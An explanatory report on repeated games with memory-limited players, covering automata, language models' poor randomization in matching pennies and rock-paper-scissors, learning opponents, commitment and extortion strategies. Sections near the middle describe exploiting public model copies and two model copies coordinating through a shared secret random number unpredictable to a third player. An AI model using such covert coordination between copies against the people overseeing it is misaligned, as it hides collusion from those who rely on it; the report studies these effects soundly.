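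A fully shared coin counts as one bit of coordination per round. If the opponents recall *k* rounds and the third player recalls *m*, the third player can limit their coordination in this game to about 6*k*/*m* bits per round, provided all memories are long. With 100 times the opponents' recall, it can limit them to about 0.06 bits per round. With six times their recall or less, the formula's limit is at least one bit, so it doesn't rule out a fully shared coin.

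No fixed multiple of the opponents' recall is enough in every game. Bavly and Peretz cite a 2013 result by Peretz that, for any multiple, there is a game in which the opponents can still coordinate almost perfectly.

For automata, the logarithms of the sizes replace the recall lengths, so protection requires a much larger automaton. If the opponents have 1,000 states each, the third player would need about 10³⁰⁰ states to limit them to 0.06 bits.

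### Do language models randomize?

A language model that samples its answers could, in principle, act like the one-state machine that tosses a coin every round, which would make its opponent's memory irrelevant. In practice, models are bad at tossing coins. Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked a model for a coin flip 200 times, and it answered heads 85% of the time. When they asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 78% of the time. When they ruled out 42, it chose 37 52% of the time.

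Part of the cause may be the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tested both kinds in rock-paper-scissors against an adversary that knew the model's probabilities for each move. Every assistant model was more predictable in some rounds than the base models were in any round.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six recent models in a version of matching pennies that pays Row up to eight times the base prize for matching on one action. In equilibrium, Row should still choose each action half the time, because Row's odds must make both actions equally good for Column, whose prizes haven't changed. At the highest prize, however, models that reasoned before replying chose the better-paid action 95 to 99.7% of the time. People did so 96% of the time in an earlier experiment.

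When both actions gave Row the same payoff, most models chose the one the prompt listed first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies as Row.

Foster read a sample of replies for games with unequal prizes. Every reply from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 calculated the equilibrium probabilities correctly, then argued for a single action. One included a statement that the model would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, followed by "But since I have to pick one".

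Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found that models considered the game-theoretic solution less often and answered more erratically when the prompt described nearly the same game in different words.

Remembering their own moves doesn't stop the models from being predictable. In a separate task without an opponent, Foster told six models to choose between two letters with equal probability, ten times in a row, and showed them their earlier choices. Five of them switched letters in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions, almost like a two-state automaton that alternates. They chose each letter about equally often, but an opponent who always expected a switch would have predicted at least 80% of these moves.

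With a random-number tool, all six models followed stated probabilities almost exactly, and their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that models are much more reliable at converting random numbers they receive into samples than at sampling directly.

### How much opponents gain

Foster measured how much the models lose by being predictable, using half of the replies to each prompt to find the opponent's best single action and the other half to test it. The table shows how much more the opponent earned than in equilibrium, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game.

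| Model | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% |

With the random-number tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna are too small to distinguish from zero. Gemma 4 stayed exploitable mainly because it rarely used the tool when the prizes were unequal. It drew a random number in only 7% of those decisions, compared with 98% when neither action offered Row a larger prize.

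These opponents need no memory during play, because they always choose the same action for a given prompt. The models' weakness therefore differs from the one in the theorems, where a player randomizes as well as its memory allows and only a vastly larger machine can beat it. Each decision in Foster's game was also a one-time choice, so the results don't show how well an opponent could learn during a long match.

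In *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025), a language model played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of ten bots designed to find patterns. The bots could see all previous moves, but the model couldn't see any. When the model chose freely, it lost consistently. When told to choose randomly, it did better but still lost on average.

When Misaki and Akiba told the model to write a random string and then calculate its move from that string, its average score was close to zero. For instance, it could add up the numerical codes of the characters, divide by three and use the remainder to choose a move. Small biases in the characters tend to cancel out in such a sum. The string still has to be secret. If a model always wrote the same string in response to the same prompt, an opponent with a copy of the model could calculate its next move.

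### Language models as exploiters

Models can also take advantage of predictable opponents. Wang and colleagues studied 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors in which some of the scripted bots followed a simple rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats the opponent's last move. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 found these patterns sooner than people and won more often overall. People who did find the patterns eventually won at a similar rate.

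Against the most complex of these rule-following bots, people and models won about as often as they would have by chance. The models also did worse against bots that adapted to their moves. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller model, won less often as the game went on, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it couldn't make good use of the growing history.

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) found a similar limit in repeated hide-and-seek. Training a small Qwen model on the opponent's action probabilities improved its predictions when the prompt described the opponent's type and settings, but worsened them when the model had to infer these from past moves. A frontier model was also better at using information about the opponent's beliefs than at inferring it.

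Some models randomize more or less depending on their opponent. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Lingyu Yang, 2025) reports that weaker models played predictably regardless of the prompt. Stronger models randomized more when told in the prompt that randomizing was the equilibrium, but stopped when they met a weaker opponent whose pattern they could exploit.

In the theory, a player draws a new secret sequence for every game, so what an opponent learns in one game is useless in the next. Foster points out that this may not hold when users rely on the same language model, because an opponent could learn the model's habits from one user and exploit them against another. When two copies of a model played as Row and reasoned about the same prompt without the random-number tool, they chose the same action at least 83% of the time, except for Gemini 3.8 Flash in one version of the game.

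Two such copies could coordinate against a third player without remembering anything, but that player could predict them both if it had access to the same model. If the copies also shared a secret random number, they could coordinate on random choices that the third player couldn't predict, which automata need a lot of memory to do.

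## How hard is it to discover an opponent's strategy by playing against it?

Most results so far assume that players know their opponent's automaton, or at least the odds of facing each possible one. Often, though, a player has to learn the opponent's strategy during the game, using moves that also count towards its payoff. How long this takes depends heavily on the game. In matching pennies, a player can learn to beat any automaton in a number of rounds that grows fairly slowly with the automaton's size, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an automaton with about fifty states can take longer to work out than any real game lasts.

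### When the player knows the opponent's machine

A player who knows the opponent's automaton can find a best response by looking for the best loop in the graph of the automaton's states. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, proved that this takes polynomial time for any fixed number of players. Polynomial time, the usual standard for an efficient algorithm, means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*³. The problem becomes hard if the number of players can grow, because the player has to track all its opponents' states at once. Three opponents with ten states each have 1,000 combinations of states, and twenty have 10²⁰.

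Every automaton has a best response that is also an automaton. However, Nachbar and Zame point out in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that there may be no automaton that can find this best response, and finding it can require a Turing machine.

A cap on the player's own number of states also makes the search harder. *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!* (Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein, 1996) cites a 1992 result by Papadimitriou that the tighter the cap, the harder it is to design the best automaton. A player with fewer states than its opponent can't give each of the opponent's states a state of its own, so it has to decide which situations to treat alike, and there may be a huge number of ways to do that.

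If the opponent is an ordinary computer program, even reading its code may not help much. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* proves that finding a best response to a polynomial-time program is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem. For example, the program could contain a large map and cooperate only after the player's moves spell out a way to color the map with three colors so that no neighboring regions match. The program can easily check the player's coloring, but finding one that works can be extremely hard.

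### When the player knows only the odds

Suppose the opponent is a machine that always cooperates, with probability *p*, or grim trigger, with probability 1 − *p*. The two machines behave identically until the player defects, so cooperating earns 3 per round but doesn't reveal which one the player faces. Defecting forever earns 4 per round against the machine that always cooperates and a long-run average of 1 against grim trigger, for an expected payoff of 1 + 3*p* per round. The player should therefore defect only if *p* exceeds 2/3.

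With more candidates, the player must track which ones it has ruled out and what state each of the others would be in. Twenty candidates with ten states each give about 10²⁰ combinations. A polynomial-time algorithm can find the best response if the number of candidates is fixed in advance, but otherwise the problem is hard.

### The combination lock

In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* (1994), Fortnow and Whang considered a player who knows nothing about the opponent except that it is a finite automaton. They used the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as this report.

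The hardest case is a machine that works like a combination lock. It defects until the other player makes a particular sequence of moves, such as C, D, C, C, D. It then cooperates as long as the other player defects, and locks again if the other player cooperates. The best response is to enter the code and then defect forever, which earns 4 points per round. A lock with *n* states can have a code of *n* − 1 moves, so there are 2^(*n*−1) possible codes.

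Every wrong code leads to the same defection, so the player never gets a hint that it is close. Codes can overlap, so each new move can complete a new attempt, but the player still can't test more than one code per round. For any search method, there is some code that it fails to enter in the first 2^(*n*−1) rounds.

| States | Possible codes | Time to try them at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
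| 21 | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 51 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36 million years |

Points lost during this search don't affect the long-run average, but they matter to a player who discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.999, the first 693 rounds carry half the total weight, and in that time the player can try less than 0.1% of a 21-state lock's codes. Each time an attempt requires it to cooperate, the player loses a point compared with always-defect, so it would do better not to search for the code.

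One objection is that nobody would choose this machine, since its owner earns 0 per round once the other player opens it. Mor and colleagues answer this by putting the lock inside a machine that supports a reasonable agreement. Half its states follow an agreed cycle of moves. If the other player departs from the cycle, the machine switches to the other half and punishes that player until they enter a randomly chosen code. The owner gets the agreed payoff from anyone who knows the cycle. If the machine has 40 states, a newcomer who has to guess each move has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting through the cycle without a mistake, and after a mistake faces about a million possible codes.

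They also describe a class of machines that a player can learn in polynomial time. These machines use the fewest states that will support a given pair of payoffs, and they group states of the same kind together. There are fewer than 24*Q*³ such machines with *Q* states, so a player facing one with 100 states has fewer than 24 million candidates to consider, compared with 10¹⁵ codes for a 50-move lock. To end a punishment, the player only has to cooperate for a certain number of rounds in a row. However, the player needs to know beforehand that its opponent belongs to this class.

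### Why matching pennies is easier to learn

In matching pennies, a player who can predict the opponent's next move wins the round whatever that move is. The opponent has no reward to withhold, so a lock would be pointless. The learner can also tell from each lost round that its prediction was wrong.

Fortnow and Whang turn this into a method that eventually wins every round against any finite automaton:

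1. The learner plays a fixed test sequence and notes the opponent's replies. If it sees the same replies again later, it assumes that the machine is in the same state as before.
2. For each set of replies, the learner keeps a list of the moves that win next. Whenever those replies recur, it plays the list and then tries heads. If heads loses, it adds tails to the list instead.
3. If a move already on the list loses, two different states must have given the same replies. The learner adds the list to the end of the test sequence, which can now tell those states apart, and starts again.
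4. Once a list has *n*² + 3*n* moves, where *n* is the number of states, the learner can read off a winning cycle and repeat it forever.

A machine with *n* states has only *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of states to tell apart, which limits how often the learner has to start again. If the learner doesn't know *n*, it guesses 2 and doubles the guess whenever the results contradict it.

Multiplying the limits in the proof gives a worst case of roughly *n*⁹/8 rounds. For 21 states, that is about 100 billion rounds, far more than the million it takes to open a lock of the same size. The worst case is smaller than the lock's only for larger machines. With 100 states, it is about 10¹⁷ rounds, compared with 6 × 10²⁹ for the lock.

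Ben-Porath's theorem says that an automaton can protect itself against any opponent that doesn't have exponentially more states. This is consistent with the theorem because the learner here is a Turing machine that writes down its test sequence, the replies and the lists. Every extra bit of notes doubles its number of possible states, so it has exponentially more states than its opponent after writing fairly little. Against a 21-state machine, less than 300 kilobytes of notes is enough.

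The method fails if the automaton can toss coins. Fortnow and Whang give an example in which no strategy is optimal. The player should play tails for a while and then switch to heads forever. Waiting *k* rounds before switching earns an expected 1 − 2^(−*k*) per round, so waiting one more round is always slightly better, but never switching earns −1.

### Machines that never forgive

Fortnow and Whang call strategies like grim trigger vengeful, because they can punish a player forever for a single early move. To learn whether an opponent is grim trigger or always-cooperate, a player has to defect, and if it is grim trigger, the player can't undo the damage. So no learner can do as well against every automaton as a player who knew the automaton from the start. Gilboa and Samet had avoided the problem by considering only automata that can always return to any earlier state.

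Fortnow and Whang keep the vengeful machines but relax the standard the learner must meet. They give the learner a finite grace period, then compare the learner only with strategies that made the same moves during that period. By this standard, a single computer program can learn to play optimally against every finite automaton in any game, although it may need exponentially many rounds against an opponent like the lock.

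The standard is very lenient. A player who defects against grim trigger in every round counts as playing optimally, because after a defection in round 1 no strategy can average more than 1 in the later rounds. The player would have averaged 3 if it had never defected to test its opponent.

### Opponents that run programs

If the opponent can be any polynomial-time program, a grace period no longer helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Fortnow and Whang describe a program that gives a larger reward the longer a player waits, but gives nothing during the wait. A player can always do better by waiting a little longer, but a player who waits forever earns nothing.

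They also describe a program against which a perfect player could average 4, while every player that is a computer program gets at most 2.5. The opponent works through a list of all possible programs, returning to each one infinitely often. In each phase of the game, it takes one program from the list and checks whether that program would have made the same move as the player in a certain earlier round. If so, the opponent defects for the whole phase. Otherwise, it cooperates.

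Each phase is about as long as all the earlier ones combined. Every computer player is on the list, so the opponent catches it repeatedly, and each time the player's average falls to at most (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. To avoid this, the player would have to know what every program on the list will do, including whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no program can work this out for every program.

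*A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) shows that this also happens outside the Prisoner's Dilemma. In every two-player game where a player's best available payoff depends on what the other does, some program has a best response that no computer can play. Such a program can even be part of a Nash equilibrium.

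Games like matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors are the exception. In these games, a learner can go through a list of all polynomial-time programs, much as Ben-Porath's large machine goes through the smaller automata, and eventually find one that predicts every move, but this may take far too long to be useful. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* studies players who must choose their moves in polynomial time and have few random bits, for example about the square root of the number of rounds. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), as modern cryptography assumes, these players can still do almost as well as if they tossed a coin every round. They do this by stretching their few random bits into a long sequence that no efficient opponent can predict.

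### How hard is it to compute an equilibrium?

Players might not need to learn about each other if they could all calculate the same equilibrium beforehand. This is feasible with two players. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) uses the folk theorem to find a pair of finite-state strategies that form an equilibrium. The method needs each player's punishment level, which is easy to compute when only one opponent does the punishing.

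*The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proves that no efficient method can find a Nash equilibrium in every repeated game with three or more players, unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable can also be solved efficiently. Even calculating how severely two players can punish a third is NP-hard.

Their proof adds a third player, the kibitzer (an onlooker who gives unwanted advice), to a one-shot game for two players. In each round, the kibitzer picks one of the players and names an action. That player must give the kibitzer the points it would have gained by taking this action instead of its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players cooperate, the kibitzer can tell Row to defect and collect 4 − 3 = 1 point. If both defect, neither would have gained by switching, so the kibitzer can't collect anything.

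The payments add up to zero, and each of the three players can avoid an expected loss by responding well to the others. In equilibrium everyone therefore gets zero, so threats and promises have no effect. The two players can hold the kibitzer to zero only by playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Anyone who can find an equilibrium of the repeated three-player game can therefore find one for any one-shot two-player game, a problem with no known efficient method. Borgs and colleagues also conclude that, with three or more players, no efficient learning algorithm can be a best reply to itself in every repeated game.

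In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) accept the proof but object that it lets players depart from an agreement in ways no efficient program could calculate. They show how to find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time for any fixed number of players, provided that secure public-key encryption exists and the players are themselves polynomial-time programs with some memory.

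The players follow an agreed sequence of moves. If one departs from it, the others use their moves to share an encrypted random number, which they then use to coordinate their punishment. The offender sees every move but can't decode the message in time. Encryption thus replaces the enormous memory that two automata would otherwise need to hide their coordination from a third. It also matters that all players move at once. When they take turns, *On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games* (Roth, Balcan and colleagues, 2009) gives an efficient method for finding approximate equilibria with any number of players.

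### What if the opponent is a public model?

Anyone who plays against an agent built on a public language model can practice on a copy. This solves the problem of vengeful machines, because the player can defect against the copy, see what happens and then start a new game. The player needs no grace period, since these experiments don't affect the real opponent.

If the player also knows the prompt and the agent sees only the last few rounds, the player may be able to write down the agent's whole strategy. With a ten-round history window, the player can show the copy each of the about one million possible histories and record its moves in a table. Chen and colleagues prove that finding a best response to such a table takes time polynomial in the table's size. With a twenty-round window, the table would be too long to fill in, so the player would have to focus on the most likely histories.

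Because a model samples its answers, each entry would be a probability, which the player can estimate by asking several times. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (Wang and Lin, 2019) shows that a player facing such an opponent always has a best response that doesn't randomize and that depends on as many past rounds as the opponent's strategy does. There may be no such best response if the player must use one strategy against several different opponents.

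A secret prompt removes much of this advantage. A developer could tell the agent to defect until the other player makes a particular sequence of twenty moves, and testing a copy of the model without that instruction wouldn't help the other player find the code. If the other player can query the agent with its prompt, it can try all of the roughly one million possible codes before the game, testing many at once and losing no points. A fifty-move code would still have too many possibilities to try.

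### How well do language models identify their opponents?

The rock-paper-scissors experiments described earlier suggest that language models are good at spotting simple patterns. The Prisoner's Dilemma is harder in one respect, because a player who always makes the same move may never see the behavior that distinguishes one opponent from another.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* tested this with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The model played 250 games of thirty rounds, fifty against each of five fixed opponents. The prompt included the last ten rounds and a stated 70% chance of another round. Payoffs were standard, except that defecting against a cooperator earned 5. The experimenters interrupted the model at various points in its reasoning and measured the probability it assigned to each type of opponent and to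 each move.

| Opponent | Identifies opponent after reasoning | Chooses best move before reasoning | Chooses best move after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Always-cooperate | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Tit-for-tat | 51% | 71% | 35% |
| Random moves | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 21% | 41% | 88% |

The model did well against the two constant opponents. Against always-cooperate, it often cooperated at first, but in the last ten rounds its average probability of defecting was 98%. It rarely identified random play, but this hardly mattered, because defecting is the best response to an opponent that ignores the player's moves.

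The 88% score against grim trigger overstates how well the model played. The model identified this opponent about as often as it would have by guessing among five options, and it usually defected early in the game. Grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection, so defecting is then the best move, and the score reflects good play only after the model had lost the chance to cooperate. Fortnow and Whang's grace period also excuses early mistakes of this kind.

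Reasoning made the model's choices worse only against tit-for-tat. As mutual defections filled the ten-round history, the model more often misidentified tit-for-tat as always-defect. After ten such rounds, the history is the same for both. But the model could have told them apart by giving up one point to cooperate once, since tit-for-tat would have cooperated in the next round. Lack of evidence is also only part of the explanation, because in 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended up with the wrong answer about tit-for-tat, it had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it.

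This was a single model of moderate size, and larger models may test their opponents more sensibly. All five opponents also used fixed strategies. If the opponent is learning too, a player can try to influence what it learns, which Mor and colleagues call training.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tried this with two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Both learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to increase its payoff. When both updated after every 20-round game and saw only the previous round, they ended up defecting against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma and earned 1 point per round.

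The experimenters then made one of the agents a "shaper". It updated only after every five games, to maximize its total payoff over all five. Its prompt included a count of how often each outcome had occurred so far. The other agent still updated after every game, so it did most of the adapting, and it treated the shaper as a fixed part of its surroundings. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken (a game in which each player wants the other to give way), the shaper steered the other agent into play that the shaper could exploit. In games where the two had more to gain by coordinating, shaping raised their combined payoff. The shaper had no access to the other agent's weights and influenced it only through its own moves.

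## Can a player gain by committing to a simple strategy?

The shaper in Garcia Segura's experiment steered its partner partly because it changed its strategy less often. A player whose strategy never changes can sometimes do even better, provided the opponent learns that strategy and responds as well as possible. Game theorists say a player commits when it fixes its strategy in a way that the opponent can learn and nobody can change afterwards.

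### How a small machine can blackmail a learner

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded versus unbounded rationality*, studied an infinitely repeated game between a player limited to finite automata and an opponent with no limits. The automata must be connected, which means the opponent can steer them from any state to any other. The opponent can therefore experiment without lasting damage, work out how the automaton behaves, and play a best response from then on. The experiments don't affect the long-run average payoff, so this strategy is dominant, meaning that it earns at least as much as any other strategy against every connected automaton.

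But the limited player knows that the opponent will end up playing a best response to whatever machine it faces, so it can pick a machine that makes the opponent's best response good for the limited player. Gilboa and Samet call this blackmail.

Here is a blackmailing machine for the standard payoffs. It starts in state A.

| State | Machine plays | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
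|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | B | P1 |
| B | D | A | P1 |
| P1 | D | P2 | P1 |
| P2 | D | A | P1 |

As long as the opponent cooperates, the machine alternates between cooperating and defecting. Any defection sends it to P1, and the opponent then has to cooperate twice in a row, for 0 points each time, before the machine cooperates again. The opponent's options are the loops that visit no state more than once:

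| Loop | Opponent's moves | Opponent's average | Machine's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | C, C | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| A, P1, P2 | D, C, C | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| A, B, P1, P2 | C, D, C, C | 1 | 3 |
| P1 | D | 1 | 1 |
| P1, P2 | C, D | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it 1.5 per round and the machine's owner 3.5. Mutual cooperation would earn each of them 3.

States B and P2 play the same action and lead to the same states, so merging them would reduce the machine to three states without changing its behavior. With only one defecting state, however, a single cooperative move would end the punishment. The opponent would then alternate between defecting and cooperating, averaging (4 + 0)/2 = 2, and the blackmail would fail.

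Blackmail works only when the two players have something to gain together. In a zero-sum game, according to *Bounded versus unbounded rationality*, the unlimited player can push the automaton's payoff down to its security level, even if the automaton isn't connected. That level is −1 in matching pennies, so committing to a deterministic machine in that game is a mistake.

### The best machine to commit to

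The player who commits is the leader, and the one who responds is the follower. The follower can always get 1 per round by defecting. This is its punishment level, and a commitment has to leave it at least that much. Zuo and Tang (2015), in *Optimal Machine Strategies to Commit to in Two-Person Repeated Games*, find the best commitment with a linear program, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. The program chooses how often each outcome should occur to maximize the leader's payoff while giving the follower at least its punishment level.

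Let x_CC, x_CD, x_DC and x_DD be the long-run shares of the four outcomes, with the leader's action first. With the standard payoffs, the problem is to maximize

3x_CC + 4x_DC + x_DD

subject to

3x_CC + 4x_CD + x_DD ≥ 1,

where the shares add up to 1 and none is negative. The solution is mutual cooperation in one-third of the rounds and a lone defection by the leader in the other two-thirds. The leader then averages 3⅔ and the follower exactly 1.

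If the follower averages exactly 1 per round, it would do equally well by always defecting, so a cautious leader offers slightly more. For example, a cycle of 100 rounds with mutual cooperation in 34 of them gives the leader an average of 3.66 per round and the follower 1.02. The small blackmailing machine already earns the leader 3.5, so a much longer cycle adds little.

Zuo and Tang also consider a leader whose machine can record more history than the follower's. Such a leader can identify the follower's machine by brute force and exploit it, so the player who commits doesn't have to be the one with less memory.

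A known last round makes commitment harder, because a threat doesn't work when no rounds are left to carry it out. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (2024), in *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*, solve this by putting the follower's worst rounds first and its best rounds, called "treats", last. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the leader could commit to the following plan and to defecting in every remaining round if the follower departs from it.

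| Rounds | Leader plays | Follower plays | Leader's points | Follower's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | D | C | 24 | 0 |
| 7–9 | C | C | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | C | D | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | | 33 | 13 |

A follower who defects from the start gets 10 points. The best round for an unplanned defection is round 9, which gives 3 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 11, still less than 13. Without commitment, each player gets 10 by backward induction.

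The plan works only if the leader cooperates in round 10, even though it knows the follower will defect. Defecting in that round would earn the leader one more point. But a follower who expected the leader to defect then would defect in round 9, to earn 4 + 1 points over the last two rounds instead of 3 + 1, and cooperation would start to break down from the end of the game backward.

For two players, Collina and colleagues give efficient methods that come closer to the leader's best possible average payoff as the game gets longer. With three players, even approximating the best commitment is NP-hard. The leader has a good reason to commit to a simple strategy, because best responses to arbitrary programs can be hard to find, and a threat doesn't influence a follower that can't work it out. Collina and colleagues construct small automata for the leader and show that the follower can efficiently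 find a best response to the randomized version.

### Extortion

The blackmailing machine earns 3.5 only if the opponent finds the best response. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described zero-determinant strategies, which fix a relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs whatever the opponent does. The best known are extortion strategies, which guarantee that the player's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is a fixed multiple of the opponent's gain.

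For a factor of 3, the player X wants

s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1),

where s_X and s_Y are the long-run average payoffs of X and its opponent Y. X remembers only the last round, and cooperates with probabilities p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD after the four outcomes, with its own move written first. The derivation takes three steps.

1. In a long game, X switches from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, give or take one. If v_CC, v_CD, v_DC and v_DD are the shares of rounds with each outcome, then (1 − p_CC)v_CC + (1 − p_CD)v_CD = p_DC v_DC + p_DD v_DD. This is true of any opponent, however much it remembers.
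2. In each outcome, subtract three times Y's gain from X's gain. The result is 2 − 6 = −4 after CC, −1 − 9 = −10 after CD, 3 + 3 = 6 after DC, and 0 after DD. The payoffs therefore have the desired relationship exactly when 4v_CC + 10v_CD = 6v_DC.
3. Divide by 20 to get 0.2v_CC + 0.5v_CD = 0.3v_DC. The equation in step 1 takes this form if X cooperates with probability 0.8 after CC, 0.5 after CD, 0.3 after DC and 0 after DD.

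Any divisor of 10 or more would also work, because it keeps all the probabilities between 0 and 1. *Nice Invincible Strategy for the Average-Payoff IPD* (Wang and Lin, 2020) gives the formula for other payoffs and factors.

Against an opponent who always cooperates, only CC and DC occur. The equation becomes 0.2v_CC = 0.3v_DC, so X cooperates in 60% of rounds and defects in 40%. X averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4 and the opponent averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so their gains are 2.4 and 0.8.

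| Opponent | Extortioner's average | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Fair coin toss every round | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Always-defect | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Another extortioner | 1 | 1 |

An opponent that cares only about its own payoff should always cooperate. With these numbers, its gain is 4/3 times the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates, and each cooperative move makes the extortioner more likely to cooperate next. So as an opponent gradually improves its own payoff, the extortioner's payoff rises three times as fast.

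The last two rows show the weakness of extortion. Tit-for-tat is a zero-determinant strategy with a factor of 1, so it forces equal payoffs. The extortioner forces its own gain to be three times its opponent's, and both conditions can hold only if neither player gains anything. When two extortioners meet, each must gain three times as much as the other, so again neither gains anything.

An extortioner never averages less than its opponent. Wang and Lin prove that a strategy with one round of memory has this property exactly when p_DD is 0, p_CD is below 1, and p_CD and p_DC add up to at most 1. The property is a modest achievement, since tit-for-tat and always-defect also have it, and always-defect earns only 1 per round against any opponent that plays a best response.

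### Does the player with the shorter memory set the rules?

Press and Dyson also claimed that the player with the shortest memory sets the rules of the game. Suppose X looks only at the last round, while Y uses a complicated strategy that depends on the whole history. After each of the four possible outcomes of a round, Y cooperates in the next round with some average frequency. A simpler Y that looks only at the last round and cooperates with those same probabilities would produce the same long-run shares of outcomes against X, and so the same payoffs for both players. Y therefore gains nothing against X by remembering more than one round.

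*Should I Remember More Than You?* (Levínský, Neyman and Zelený, 2020) gives a condition under which a similar result holds for other kinds of memory. A player must be able to update its memory using only what it currently remembers and the latest round, as automata and players with bounded recall can. Its opponent then has a best response that uses the same information and doesn't randomize, even if the player does.

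Their counterexample is a player whose memory breaks this rule. It rewards its opponent in round 2 for playing action 1 in round 1, and in round 4 for playing action 2 in round 3, but the player's memory doesn't distinguish round 1 from round 3. An opponent with the same kind of memory must treat those rounds alike, so it can't be sure of both rewards. An opponent that can count rounds collects both, so better memory is an advantage here.

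*Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity* (LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues, 2026) extends the claim about both players' payoffs to games with discounting, provided the first player's memory covers a limited number of rounds. It also shows that the kind of information a player remembers matters as well as the amount. In one example, a player always cooperates if the opponent's last two moves were both C, cooperates with probability 0.85 if one was, and never cooperates if neither was. Among strategies that look only at the other player's last two moves, this is a best response to itself and earns 2 per round in the paper's version of the game. A player that alternates between cooperating and defecting earns 2.05 against it and needs to remember only its own last move.

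A player can sometimes respond optimally with less memory than its opponent uses. *Can I afford to remember less than you?* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2025) proves this for additive games, in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff. If the opponent responds only to the player's last *n* moves, some best response depends only on the player's own last *n* − 1 moves. The standard payoffs are additive, because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other's by 3. A player therefore needs no memory to respond optimally to tit-for-tat, which depends only on the player's last move.

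The player who enforces a payoff relationship doesn't need a long memory either. According to Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, if any strategy can enforce a relationship in a discounted game, a player can enforce it knowing only the opponent's last move and the probabilities with which it chose its own. In additive cases, the opponent's last move is enough. With the standard payoffs, a player can extort with a factor of 3 by always defecting after a defection and cooperating 60% of the time after a cooperation.

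Discounting makes this slightly harder because each reply comes a round late and counts for less. If the discount factor is δ, the extortioner has to open with a defection and return cooperation with probability 0.6/δ, which is possible only if δ is at least 0.6. Forcing equal payoffs would require a probability of 1/δ, which is more than 1. Dimou and McAvoy prove that no strategy, however complex, can force equal payoffs in the discounted Prisoner's Dilemma.

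The claim is right when a player faces a fixed strategy that it knows, at least for the usual kinds of memory. But "sets the rules" is too strong, because a longer memory still helps a player identify its opponent's strategy, and the player with more memory can also commit first. The extortioner also gets only 1 per round if its opponent won't cooperate.

### Refusals and clashes

Refusing hurts the extortioner more than the opponent. An opponent that always defects loses 0.8 points per round, while the extortioner loses 2.4. Against the blackmailing machine, the opponent loses 0.5 and the machine loses 2.5. If an opponent were known to refuse any deal worth less than 3 points per round, blackmail would be pointless, and the other player would do better to offer mutual cooperation.

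This shows a limit of Gilboa and Samet's dominant strategy. It does best against any given machine, but it also affects which machine the other player picks. An unlimited player known to use grim trigger could expect the other player to pick a machine that cooperates, and would earn 3 instead of 1.5. Refusing in this way is also a commitment, and it has to be just as believable.

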